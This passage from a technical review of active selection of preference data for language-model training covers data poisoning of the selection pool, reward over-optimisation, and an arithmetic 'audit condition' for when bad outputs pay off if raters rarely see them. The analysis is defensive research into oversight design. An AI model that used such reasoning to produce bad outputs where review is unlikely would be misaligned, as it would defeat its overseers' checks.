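| Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics | 69.2% | 70.9% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, physics | 35.9% | 44.1% | 52.5% |

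The combined rule beat random choice in five of the six cases. Both its parts come from Muldrew and colleagues, as in the experiment by Oh and colleagues. Xu and colleagues write that the confidence part favours pairs with low confidence, while Oh and colleagues do the opposite and pick the pairs with the widest gaps. If both descriptions are accurate, only the version that chose close pairs did better than random choice, which agrees with the results of Yang and colleagues.

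Two other differences could matter as much. Labels based on known answers contain very little of the disagreement that makes close pairs wasteful for human raters, and the budget was only 1,200 labels. Qwen3-4B could already solve most of the school problems, and the choice of pairs made hardly any difference on them. This fits Oh and colleagues' suggestion that selection has less room to improve strong models.

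*COACT*'s own method did even better in the final round, but it also trains on pairs that the policy labels itself, so its advantage can't be attributed to selection alone.

### Preference variance

A rule can also choose which prompts to label. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores a prompt by how much the predicted verdicts differ across pairs of responses to it. If p is the predicted probability that one response beats another, the preference variance is the average of (p − 0.5)² over all ordered pairs. It is 0 if p is 0.5 for every pair, and can't exceed 0.25.

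Suppose a reward model gives five responses to one prompt the rewards 0, 0, 0, 0 and −10, and five responses to another 3, 3, 0, 0 and −3. The first prompt has a wider maximum gap (10 versus 6) but a lower preference variance (0.10 versus 0.17), because only four of its ten response pairs differ in reward. The logistic function also flattens large differences, so a gap of 10 adds hardly more to the variance than a gap of 6.

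Guo and colleagues prove that the length of the DPO gradient for a prompt is at most

C × (preference variance)^(1/3),

where C depends on the policy and on the length of the responses. A prompt with an eighth of the variance therefore has half the ceiling. The variance in this formula comes from the policy's own predictions, which limits what the formula can justify. At the start of DPO, the policy usually equals its reference model and predicts 50% for every pair. The bound would then make the gradient zero, yet real labels do move the policy. The bound can hold only if the labels follow the policy's own predictions.

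In practice, Guo and colleagues compute the variance from a separate reward model. They extend the proof to this case by adding error terms, including the largest disagreement between the reward model and the policy. That term can easily exceed 0.25, the maximum possible variance, so the evidence for the rule comes mainly from experiments.

The starting policy wrote the responses once, before training, and the reward model marked the best and worst response to each prompt. Separate policies were then trained on the highest-variance half of the prompts, a random half, and the lowest-variance half. Across two policies and two prompt sets, training on the high-variance half beat training on the random half by 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a judge model compares responses, after correction for length. On the similar Arena-Hard test, the lead was 1.2 to 2.4 points.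 Choosing prompts by highest variance also beat choosing them by widest reward gap, even with a reward model of only 1 billion parameters.

The gains are modest, and the main experiment saved no labels because the reward model had to score every response before the rule could choose a prompt. A project with human raters could use an inexpensive reward model to choose prompts and have people rate only the responses to those prompts.

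In a different experiment, Guo and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a public set of about 60,000 prompts with responses from many models. Training on the tenth of the prompts with the highest variance gave a win rate of 37.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, while training on the whole dataset never gave more than 36.5%. The comparison did not include a random tenth, which might also have done well, since Yang and colleagues found that extra labels can make a policy worse. Guo and colleagues also describe the UltraFeedback labels as human, but other researchers list it among the datasets that a judge model scored.

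### Selecting from the responses of thirty models

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, report much larger gains. Their pool comes from 30 open models with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters. The pipeline handles 64 prompts at a time:

1. Each of the 30 models writes a response to each prompt.
2. An ensemble of small networks, which share the frozen embeddings of an existing reward model, predicts every response's reward and an interval around it.
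3. A selection rule picks two responses per prompt.
4. A judge model with 235 billion parameters scores both for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well they follow instructions. The response with the higher average wins.
5. The ensemble trains on all the labels so far, and the next batch begins.

Melikidze and colleagues designed two rules that look for large differences in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a random reward for each response from its interval and picks the response with the highest draw. It then draws again and picks the response with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest possible gap, which is the top of one response's interval minus the bottom of the other's. Suppose the intervals are 2.5 to 3.5 for response A, −0.5 to 0.5 for B, and −2.5 to 3.5 for C. DeltaUCB pairs A with C because A could be better than C by as much as 6 points,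 but better than B by at most 4.

The table lists these rules and seven others by the average gap between the two responses' scores, which the judge gives on a scale from 1 to 5. The last two columns show the gain, in percentage points, from training an 8-billion-parameter model on the resulting pairs. The policy's gain is the average over four benchmarks, and the reward model's is on RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models prefer the right response.

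| Rule | Average gap | Policy gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMinLCB: a strong response and its closest rival | 0.18 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.27 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| InfoMax: the least certain verdict | 0.51 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| UltraFeedback's rule: best of four and a random other | 0.94 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Random choice | 0.96 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| DeltaQwen: always the same large and small model | 1.63 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
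| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| DRTS | 2.78 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| MaxMin: the judge's best and worst of all 30 | 3.32 | 11.1 | 31.8 |

Double Thompson sampling did worse than random choice on both measures, although it did best in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiments with simulated raters at Google DeepMind. Melikidze and colleagues took most of their ensemble's settings from that work. They attribute the poor result to Thompson sampling's success at finding good responses. The winners in its pairs scored 4.86 on average and the losers 4.58, so the policy learned little from the labels.

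#### The claim of one-sixth of the labels

Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB did better than policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. The claim that the pipeline needs as little as one-sixth of the labels comes from this result. The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the whole original dataset. The lay summary of *ActiveUltraFeedback* on the conference's website limits the claim of savings to some settings.

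Repeated runs further weaken the case for reward models, leaving little evidence of an advantage over random choice. Over five random seeds, the average reward-model gain was 27.7 points for DRTS and 28.2 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the 27.8 in the table for random choice, though some settings differed between experiments, so the figures may not be fully comparable. The policy gains were 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB, still more than twice the figure for random choice.

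The label count also excludes the preference data already used to train the reward model on which the ensemble was built. That training let the ensemble identify many bad responses before any new labels were collected. DeltaQwen used no labels and gave the largest policy gain of any rule. It always treated a 32-billion-parameter model's response as better than a 0.6-billion-parameter model's. For this policy, much of the benefit seems to come from imitating stronger models, and a selection rule mainly has to avoid pairing two strong responses. DeltaQwen lost its advantage when DPO was replaced with either of two similar training methods. On large datasets, random choice did much better with those methods than with DPO.

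The pool also comes from thirty models of very different sizes rather than from the policy, so it contains larger gaps between responses than eight responses from one policy usually do. A rule that looks for large gaps would find fewer of them in an on-policy pool, and might pick oddities such as empty or garbled responses. Generating 30 responses per prompt is also expensive, so Melikidze and colleagues suggest choosing which models to use before generating any responses.

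### Why the results disagree

The table sets these studies beside earlier ones that made a similar comparison.

| Study | Pool | Labels | What improved or failed to | Baseline | Cost of selection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Fixed | Human | Reward-model accuracy | Random pairs | Ensemble scores 16 pairs per pick | No significant gain |
| Melo and colleagues | Fixed | Human | Preference-model likelihood | Random pairs | Embeddings once, then small adapters | 33% fewer labels |
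| Lin and colleagues | Fresh each round | Reward model | Policy | Random pairs | Gradients for every pair | Higher reward in most settings |
| Oh and colleagues | Fresh each cycle | Judge models | Policy | Random pairs | 20 times the time per cycle | No consistent gain |
| Yang and colleagues | Fresh each round | Reward model | Policy | Random pairs | Eight responses per prompt | Close pairs better, wide gaps worse |
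| Xu and colleagues | Fresh each round | GPT-5 with answers | Policy | Random pairs | Several responses per prompt | Usually better |
| Guo and colleagues | Policy's responses, written once | Reward model | Policy | Random half of prompts | Five scored responses per prompt | Slightly better |
| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 other models | Judge model | Policy and reward model | Random pairs and fixed rules | 30 responses per prompt | Much better policy, reward model unclear |

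Freshness alone doesn't explain the disagreement. Selection helped in three of the four studies with fresh pools but failed in the fourth, and the two studies with fixed pools and human labels also disagree with each other. The kind of label doesn't explain it either, though no study in the table combined fresh responses with human raters. Most of the policy results measure how well a policy satisfied a model's preferences. The exceptions are Xu and colleagues' results, which measure accuracy on problems with known answers, and part of Melikidze and colleagues' average, which includes tests of mathematics, instruction following and truthfulness. Melikidze and colleagues' judge agreed with people 62.7% of the time on one benchmark.

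A higher score for the reward model also doesn't guarantee a better policy. When Melikidze and colleagues labelled pairs with a reward model that beat their judge on RewardBench 2, the trained policies became significantly worse. Results for the same selection rule can therefore differ between studies that measure only the reward model and studies that measure only the policy.

Studies use the same names for different selection rules. "Uncertainty" means unpredictable wording in one study, a close verdict in another and disagreement within an ensemble in a third. Random selection also produces different kinds of pairs depending on the pool. Two outputs drawn at random from 30 models differ by an average of about one point out of five and often come from a strong model and a weak one, whereas two drawn from a single policy may be versions of the same answer.

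### Do close pairs teach a reward model and clear gaps teach a policy?

One proposal that would reconcile many of these results is that close pairs are best for training a reward model, while pairs with a clear gap in quality are best for training a policy. Accuracy tests count every pair equally, so a reward model must rank close pairs correctly too. A policy's performance suffers little if it confuses two nearly equal responses, but it must learn to avoid bad ones.

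The experiments with 30 models support only the part about policies. All four rules with an average gap above 1.5 points gave policy gains of more than 11 points, and none of the others reached 5. But the two rules with the closest pairs gave worse reward models than random choice. Close pairs in that pool were mostly two excellent responses, so the reward models were trained on few bad ones. DeltaQwen had wide gaps and gave the worst reward model, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety. Variety seems to matter more for training a reward model than the size of the gap.

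Yang and colleagues got their best policies from close pairs. This appears to contradict the part about policies, mostly because the two studies used different kinds of gap. Melikidze and colleagues looked for a gap in quality as predicted by a separate reward model, while Yang and colleagues measured the gap in the policy's implied reward, which reflects what DPO has already taught the policy.

Let q be the share of raters who prefer response A, and p the probability that the policy's implied rewards give to that verdict. The DPO update from one label is proportional to 1 − p if the rater picks A and to −p otherwise. On average it is

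q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p.

| | Policy predicts 50% | Policy predicts 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of raters prefer A | 0.45 | 0 |
| 55% of raters prefer A | 0.05 | −0.40 |

A pair with a clear difference in quality pushes the policy strongly if the policy hasn't learned that difference yet, and not at all if it has. The pairs in the top left have a wide gap in quality and a small gap in implied reward, so both teams' findings would support choosing them. Their labels are also reliable. When a pair splits raters 55 to 45, the noise in one label is about ten times as large as the average push, so it takes around 100 labels for the noise in their average to shrink to the size of the push. The same formula applies to a reward model, with p as the reward model's own prediction, which is another reason to doubt that the two kinds of model need opposite pairs.

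The formula leaves out how much the two responses differ and whether what the policy learns from them generalizes to other prompts. It also doesn't fully fit Yang and colleagues' data. When their policy showed a wide gap between two responses, its ranking agreed with PairRM's only 63% of the time. Many of those labels should therefore have corrected a confident mistake, as in the right-hand column, yet the policies trained on them did worst. They suspect overfitting.

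Neither team tested a rule that selects pairs with both a wide gap in quality and a small gap in implied reward. Such a rule would need a predictor of the raters' verdicts separate from the policy, and it would miss any pair on which that predictor is confidently wrong.

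## When an outsider adds items to the pool

Comparisons with random choice usually assume that nobody has placed items in the pool to influence what raters see. But real pools often contain text from the public, so anyone with an account may be able to add to them. OpenAI's moderation pipeline drew on production traffic, and *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025), a paper on certifying models against harmful training data, points out that feedback datasets typically come from people using a model "in the wild".

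An outsider who can add items to the pool, but can't change the labels that honest raters give them, can still do harm if the selection rule favours the added items. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) distinguish two aims in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*. An availability attack lowers a model's accuracy until it is unusable. A backdoor attack teaches the model to misbehave only when an input contains a certain pattern, leaving its accuracy on other inputs intact. An outsider who achieves neither aim can still waste the rating budget.

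### What the outsider knows

Uniform random sampling doesn't depend on the content of items, so knowing about the model doesn't help an outsider get more items selected. Under any other rule, the outsider needs to predict which items will score highly. That may require knowing the rule, having access to the current model or a good imitation of it, and having some idea of what else is in the pool.

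Published attacks range from white-box, where the attacker knows the model and any defence completely, to black-box, where the attacker can only send the model inputs and observe its outputs. The example below assumes the worst case, in which the outsider knows the rule and can compute every score. An outsider who knew less would get fewer hostile items to raters. For instance, if only a fifth of the hostile items scored as highly as intended, uncertainty sampling might select 100 of them instead of 500.

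### The same 500 items under different rules

Of 10,000 items in a pool, 500 are hostile, and raters can judge 500 in total.

| Rule | Hostile items among the 500 rated | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random choice | About 25 | None |
| Draws from clusters in proportion to size | About 25 | None |
| Uncertainty sampling | Up to 500 | Hostile items have the highest scores |
| Even split of uniform and uncertainty | Up to about 262 | Hostile items have the highest scores |
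| Core-set | Up to 500 | Hostile items are far from everything, including each other |
| Core-set | About 1 | Hostile items are near-copies of one another |
| Highest typicality, without clustering | Up to 500 | Hostile items are near-copies of one another |

Random choice selects 25 hostile items on average, and between 16 and 34 in about 95% of draws. Under the even split, the 250 uniform draws include 12 or 13 hostile items, and the other 250 labels may all go to hostile ones. Whatever the outsider does, the developer still gets labels for at least a random sample of about 238 genuine items. If a share e of the labels is assigned uniformly, the worst case is 500 − 475e hostile items on average, so e must be at least 0.53 to keep hostile items to half of the labels.

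Importance weights can further reduce the influence of the hostile items. If only hostile items have positive uncertainty scores and e is 0.5, each hostile label gets a weight of about 0.095 and each genuine label a weight of 2. The weights total 25 for hostile labels and 475 for genuine ones, the same proportions as in the pool. The 262 labels on hostile items are still wasted, and the weights may have little effect on a large reward model trained end to end.

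Coverage and density rules have opposite weaknesses. A core-set rule is a coverage rule that picks the item farthest from those already labelled, so it may pick isolated hostile items one by one. Sener and Savarese's allowance of one outlier in 10,000 items would exclude only one of the 500. Near-copies hardly affect a core-set rule, because labelling one covers the rest.

Near-copies affect density rules because they make their neighbourhood look crowded. If each hostile item is 0.01 away from its 20 nearest neighbours, its typicality is 100, compared with 2 for an output whose neighbours are 0.5 away. TypiClust limits this effect by taking only one item from each cluster. Removing near-copies before selection works for any density rule and would reduce the 500 to one or a few. But it doesn't remove isolated items, and it changes the pool's make-up if genuine users often send the same request.

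An outsider can also interfere with the clusters. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes attacks that add points between two clusters so that the algorithm merges them. A rule that takes one item per cluster would then send raters one item instead of two.

### Attacks on classifiers of images and sound

In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (Müller and Böttinger, 2021), uncertainty sampling selected all 500 hostile photographs from a pool in which genuine ones outnumbered them by about eight to one. The classifier, which used embeddings from a frozen, publicly available network, started with 20 genuine labels and requested 500 more. Random sampling would have selected about 63 hostile photographs. Accuracy on new photographs was 34%, compared with 86% when the pool contained no hostile ones.

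The outsider knew only the frozen network, not the selection rule or the classifier, so keeping a selection rule secret may give little protection. Raters labeled the hostile items correctly, but the frozen network could barely distinguish them from one another, so the labels did not resolve the classifier's uncertainty. Retraining the network removed the effect completely but requires more labels than a new project has.

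BAL-PM and several other methods for preference data also rely on frozen embeddings. Müller and Böttinger tested only selection by entropy. A rule that also required variety would probably have resisted their attack, because it would have treated the hostile items as near-copies. An outsider who expected such a rule could try to make the items less alike.

A developer with a trusted validation set would notice a fall in accuracy from 86% to 34%. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis describe this check, which rejects new data if training on it lowers accuracy on clean examples. The check would probably miss a backdoor, which leaves that accuracy unchanged. In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that an outsider with access to an image classifier's parameters could exploit uncertainty sampling to plant a backdoor, using correctly labelled items that made up at most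 1% of the pool.

### A mixed rule that withstood an attack

An earlier attack by Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2014), in *Adversarial Active Learning*, placed items near a classifier's decision boundary, where uncertainty sampling looks for them. A different group, Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, re-examined it and found several assumptions unrealistic:

- The outsider knew the true joint distribution of items and labels, which is enough to build the best possible classifier.
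- The outsider knew the exact classifier after every round of labelling. Working it out would take many test inputs between rounds, and far more with thousands of features than with the two in the 2014 example.
- The attack appeared to depend on raters mislabelling some of the added items.

In the 2017 experiments, the outsider still knew the labelled items, the pool and the current boundary, but not the true distribution. The outsider added one item before each selection, and the labels were correct. The learner was a linear classifier that started with ten labelled items and 190 unlabelled ones. One test used two-dimensional points and the other used images of handwritten 5s and 6s, with ten trials each.

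At each step, the defence used an expected-utility rule with probability p and uncertainty sampling otherwise. The expected-utility rule picks the item whose label should most improve the classifier's predictions across all the data. The table gives the results for the handwritten digits.

| Rule | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | Best | Worst, and always selected the added item |
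| Expected utility | Fastest start, but a worse final boundary | Fastest start, but a worse final boundary |
| Mixtures with p of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | All similar | Better as p rose, with a fast, steady fall in error at 0.75 |
| Random choice | Poor | Good |

On the two-dimensional points, the attack lowered accuracy under uncertainty sampling for only about the first 15 labels. Once the boundary was nearly right, added items close to it may even have helped refine it. The attack delayed learning for much longer on the digits, which have 784 features. Miller and colleagues conclude that the mixture defeats the attack and doesn't significantly reduce accuracy or speed when there is no attack.

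This attack was easy for the defence to counter, however, because the outsider always added the item with the lowest expected utility, which the expected-utility rule would choose last. The outsider also didn't adapt to the mixture. One who knew about it could add items that both rules favour. Mixing in uniform draws doesn't have this weakness, because an outsider can't make an item more likely to be drawn.

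Some of the added images showed a 5 and a 6 superimposed, and a second classifier labeled them. A person might have refused to label them as either digit. Miller and colleagues suggest letting raters reject items they can't classify. This would keep many strange items out of the training set, but raters would still spend time looking at them.

### Predictions that limited corruption can't make wrong

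Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, study what a learner can guarantee if an adversary has corrupted at most a fraction η of the data. The adversary can change both items and labels, and may know in advance which prediction to attack. For each new item, the learner either declines to answer or gives a prediction and a corruption level. The prediction is certain to be correct if the actual corruption does not exceed that level.

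Earlier certificates guaranteed only that corruption couldn't change a prediction. This is a weaker guarantee because the prediction can still be wrong. For example, corruption can't change the predictions of a spam filter that passes every message, but many of those predictions are wrong.

The method keeps every candidate model that gets at most a share η of the labels wrong. If one candidate is right about all the genuine data, it can be wrong only on corrupted items, so the method keeps it. Whenever all the remaining models agree on a new item, their prediction must therefore be correct.

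Suppose items lie evenly between 0 and 1, and the true rule is a threshold at 0.5. A threshold at 0.6 misclassifies 10% of the items. An adversary with η = 5% can corrupt half of those and lower that threshold's apparent error to 5%, so the learner can't rule it out. The learner can rule out any threshold more than 0.1 from 0.5. It can therefore certify at least the 80% of items that lie below 0.4 or above 0.6, and Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner with this guarantee can do better.

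The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows. For linear classifiers on data spread evenly through a ball, the learner can certify over 80% of items with nine dimensions and 1% corruption. With 4,096 dimensions, the size of LLaMA 7B's embeddings, the same formula gives no guarantee once corruption exceeds about 0.25%.

#### Why the first queries may all be corrupted

An active learner labels only part of the pool, which helps an adversary. If the learner follows a fixed procedure, an adversary who knows it can work out which items will go to raters and corrupt those. An adversary who can corrupt a fraction η of a pool of m items may therefore corrupt all of the first ηm queries. With 10,000 items and η = 5%, that is 500 queries, the whole budget in the earlier example, so raters might never see a genuine item.

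Balcan and colleagues' first active method accepts this risk. It goes through the pool in order and requests a label only if the remaining models disagree about the item. It drops a model after more than ηm mistakes. The guarantee is as strong as if raters had labelled the whole pool, but the number of labels is on the order of

θ(ηm + d),

ignoring logarithms. Here d is again the flexibility of the models, and θ measures how widely nearly correct models disagree (it is 2 in the threshold example). Because of the term ηm, the method saves many labels only if corruption is rare.

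The second method draws candidates at random from the pool, and the adversary must corrupt the data without knowing the draws. Only 5% of the candidates are then corrupted on average, and the number of labels no longer grows with the pool. But the guarantee holds only with high probability and covers fewer predictions, at least about 50% of items in the threshold example instead of 80%. The second method saves the most labels in large pools, while in the smallest pool for which the guarantees hold, the two methods need roughly the same number.

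An outsider who can't change labels is weaker than one who can. If some candidate model fits the honest labels on both genuine and hostile items, the hostile items can use up the labeling budget but can't rule that model out. Müller and Böttinger's attack did more damage because no classifier using the frozen embeddings could fit the hostile items.

The guarantees also assume that some candidate model fits all the genuine labels, which is never true of preference data. Balcan and colleagues extend the method for fully labelled data to cases where no model fits them all. This extension requires an upper limit on the best model's error rate to be known in advance, and a certified prediction can be wrong if every low-error model is wrong about that item.

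### Preference data for language models

No published study appears to have tested how selection rules perform when an outsider adds unlabelled items to a pool of preference pairs for language models. In most research on attacking preference data, the attacker controls the labels. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), the attacker injects labelled pairs. These were hard to detect, but training the reward model and the language model on separate data made the attack less effective. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyses an attacker who generates preference data to produce a chosen policy. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes defences against reversed labels.

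*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites theoretical work by Nika and colleagues, who found that an attacker may need to inject many pairs to mislead training on a fixed dataset. That requirement offers less protection if a selection rule can turn 5% of the pool into half or more of the training data, although their attacker also chose the labels.

The closest test on language models is *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (2026). It concerns instruction tuning, in which a model learns from example responses instead of comparisons. The outsider adds finished records to the pool, and automatic selectors choose from the pool by estimated influence, difficulty or quality, without human raters. The paper measures whether hostile records make up a larger or smaller share of the selected data than of the pool, which can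 be done before training a model.

A developer could use a similar measure for preference pairs by adding marked test items that should score highly to the pool and counting how many the rule selects. In the pool of 10,000, the hostile share of the selected items equals the hostile share of the pool under random choice, but is up to 10.5 times as high under the even split and up to 20 times as high under uncertainty sampling. The results would depend on how the pool is built. An outsider may be able to add whole pairs to a fixed pool, but can add only prompts to an on-policy pool because the policy writes the responses.

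## When the model being trained shapes the pool

The policy writes every response in an on-policy pool, whereas an outsider can usually add only part of a pool. Each round of training changes what the policy writes next, so training can fill the pool with outputs that a selection rule handles badly, even if nobody intends it.

### Over-optimisation

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those the reward model overrates. Past some point, the policy's scores keep rising while the quality of its outputs falls, which is called over-optimisation. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

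A reward model error that affects few responses at first can come to affect much of the pool. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, training that reaches its optimum multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the predicted reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose 0.1% of the starting policy's responses contain a needless apology. They are no better than the rest, but the reward model scores them 2 points higher on average, with the same spread of scores. If β is 0.5, their odds rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, and they become 5.2% of the pool. If β is 0.25, they become 75%.

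In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation with a second reward model that was not used in training. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains, the gap between the two models' scores shows how far the policy has adapted to quirks of the one used in training. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), the second model's score usually rises at first and later falls.

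Uncertainty sampling tends to miss such errors. When one response in a pair is apologetic and the other is ordinary, the average reward gap is 2, so the model typically gives the apologetic response an 88% chance of winning. When both responses contain an apology, the gap is often small and the rule may select the pair, but the label then provides no evidence about whether raters like apologies.

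The table uses 10,000 responses, of which 5.2% are apologetic. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and raters can judge 500 pairs.

| Rule for choosing pairs | Expected pairs with one apologetic and one ordinary response |
|---|---|
| Random pairs from the pool | 49 |
| Margin sampling among random pairs | 19 |
| The 500 highest-scoring responses, each with a random response from the starting policy | About 270 |

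Rating high-scoring outputs works well here because training promotes the errors that score highest, but this method doesn't find every error. A dangerous answer that deserves −5 and gets 0 is overrated by 5 points, but its score may be only average for the pool. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) suggests a more active search, in which a second agent looks for situations that the trained system scores high and people score low.

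An ensemble helps only when its members make different errors, so the ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues trained reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* adds that using different seeds or models doesn't guarantee different errors on the outputs that optimisation reaches.

Good average accuracy can hide the problem. *CriticHack* (2026) examined Robometer, a model that scores videos of robots at work. It distinguished success from failure well overall, but on a drawer task its success detector accepted a larger share of attempts with the wrong object than of real successes. Optimising against its scores could increase both the success rate and the number of wrong-object failures.

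There is also evidence that a reward model can stay accurate as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked a judge model's scores against an answer key for all 25,600 responses in each training run. The judge stayed calibrated as the policy's answers changed, and its average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. But when only one of eight answers was right, the judge ranked it highest just 59.3% of the time. The tasks had known answers, so the result may not apply to preferences.

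Another remedy is to retrain the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) weights each old label by how much more likely the current policy is to write that response than the starting policy was. In the example with β at 0.5, a label on an apologetic response would get a weight of about 52. The method improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks without new labels. But it can't correct errors on responses that the starting policy never wrote, and the developer needs to know the starting policy's probabilities.

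### Scores from the policy and scores from a separate model

Some selection rules use scores computed from the policy's own probabilities, such as the implied reward in DPO or the unpredictability of the policy's wording. Each training step changes these scores directly, even for responses already in the pool. If mistaken labels teach a policy to favour apologetic responses, the gap in implied reward between apologetic and other responses widens. Margin sampling favours pairs with small gaps, so it becomes less likely to select the pairs that would correct the mistake.

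If a separate, fixed model computes the selection scores, training the policy can change them only by changing the outputs. A developer can keep a set of old responses and rescore them to confirm that their scores haven't changed. But if the scoring model also supplies the rewards, training still pushes the outputs towards its errors. A model used only for selection avoids that direct pressure, though it may share errors with the reward model if both started from the same pretrained model.

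Some designs fall in between. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the numbers inside the network as it processes a response, so that the rewards adapt as the policy changes. It supports this idea by comparing eight over-optimised outputs with eight normal ones, which is a very small sample. The design also makes the scores depend partly on numbers that training changes directly.

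Uniform random choice uses no score, so training can't change an item's selection probability.

### The audit condition

So far, the policy has needed no tendency to respond to the selection rule. Now suppose its behaviour does depend on how likely raters are to see an output. Compared with an acceptable output, a bad one gains g if it goes unrated and loses L if raters see it. Let q be its selection probability. Its expected gain is

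(1 − q)g − qL.

This is negative, so the bad output doesn't pay, if

q > g / (g + L).

If g = 1 and L = 19, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Rating 500 of 10,000 outputs at random gives a q of exactly 5%, so a bad output breaks even, and a slightly larger penalty L or rating budget would make it a losing choice. If half of the 500 labels went to uncertainty sampling, the random half would guarantee a q of only 2.5%, and L would have to exceed 39 to make a bad output a losing choice.

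If q = 0, the expected gain is g, however large L is. Plain uncertainty sampling creates regions where q = 0 wherever the model is confident enough, and a core-set rule can create them around outputs that raters have already judged. An average selection rate of 5% across the pool doesn't help if the rate is zero where the bad outputs are. Mixing in uniform draws keeps the rate above zero everywhere in the pool.

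The threshold can also vary by type of output. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 outputs are medical advice, where a bad answer gains 4 instead of 1 and still loses 19. The threshold for medical advice is then 4/23, or about 17%. Meeting both thresholds takes about 17 medical labels and 495 others, only 12 more labels in total than a flat 5% rate would require.

The model assumes that raters recognise a bad output when they see one. If they do so with probability d, and a bad output they miss still gains g, the condition becomes

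qd > g / (g + L).

With g = 1, L = 19 and d = 0.5, q must exceed 10%. If raters notice the fault less than 5% of the time, the model gains on average from the bad output even if they rate every output. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that raters make mistakes because they lack time, attention or care, and warns that models can exploit the difference between what is good and what people approve of. More ratings of the same quality won't remove that difference.

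The condition also fails for a single act that does irreversible harm. If q is 5%, such an act has a 95% chance of going unreviewed, and a rating given afterwards can't undo the harm. Even the largest penalty available in training may be smaller than the harm.

Finally, reinforcement learning doesn't require the policy to represent q or compute expected payoffs. If unrated bad outputs earn g and rated ones earn −L, their average reward is the expression above, so training should discourage them on average once q passes the threshold. But if q is 5% and a policy writes 20 bad outputs, there is a 36% chance (0.95^20) that raters see none of them, and training would then reinforce all 20. A policy may also have learned behaviors that new penalties affect only weakly. The audit condition is therefore a guide to setting selection probabilities, and it comes from arithmetic, not from experiments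 on language models.

### Random checks after the decision

In the audit condition, q is the probability that an output is selected, given everything the policy can observe as it writes. If the policy could predict which outputs raters would see, an overall selection rate of 5% would provide little deterrence.

In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Paul Christiano proposed a way to prevent this. The system first makes a decision, and a random draw then determines whether a person will label it for training. If the system can't predict the draw, it can't distinguish the cases used for training from the rest. Christiano recommends this mainly for thinking about extreme cases, and would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographic random number generator to choose training cases.

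A related proposal, *Human in counterfactual loop*, has the system consult a person with a very small probability each time it is about to act. Otherwise, the system does what it predicts the person would have told it to do.

Unpredictable draws make the rated outputs representative, but they don't make raters more perceptive, and rare failures can still escape a small sample.

### Low-stakes alignment

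In 2021, Christiano described when it is enough to correct a system after it makes mistakes. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that what matters is average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

Suppose the system makes T decisions. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost, assuming the system behaves as intended afterwards, and let k be the number of decisions between collecting data and using the retrained system. The aim is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a system that does what people intend, within a constant multiple of

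ρk√T.

A limit of this kind is called a regret bound. The total grows more slowly than T, so the average shortfall per decision shrinks. With ρ = 1 and k = 100, ignoring constants, the bound is 0.1 per decision after a million decisions and 0.01 after 100 million. If one decision could fall short by a million, the bound after 100 million decisions would be 10,000 per decision, which is too large to be useful.

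Christiano argues that changes in the inputs then matter less. The system may behave badly for a while when it gets a new kind of input, but retraining corrects it before the losses become large. This also applies to changes that the policy causes in the pool. The main remaining problem is finding a good training signal.

The signal has to be unbiased, meaning that on average it equals an output's true value. Randomly chosen ratings can supply such a signal if the ratings are right on average. If raters judge a random 5% of outputs and the developer applies importance weights, the average training signal is the same as if they had judged all of them. The signal is noisier, though, and in standard regret bounds the extra noise can raise the shortfall by a factor of up to √20, or about 4.5. If a rule gives some outputs no chance of being rated (q = 0), no choice of weights can make the signal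 unbiased.

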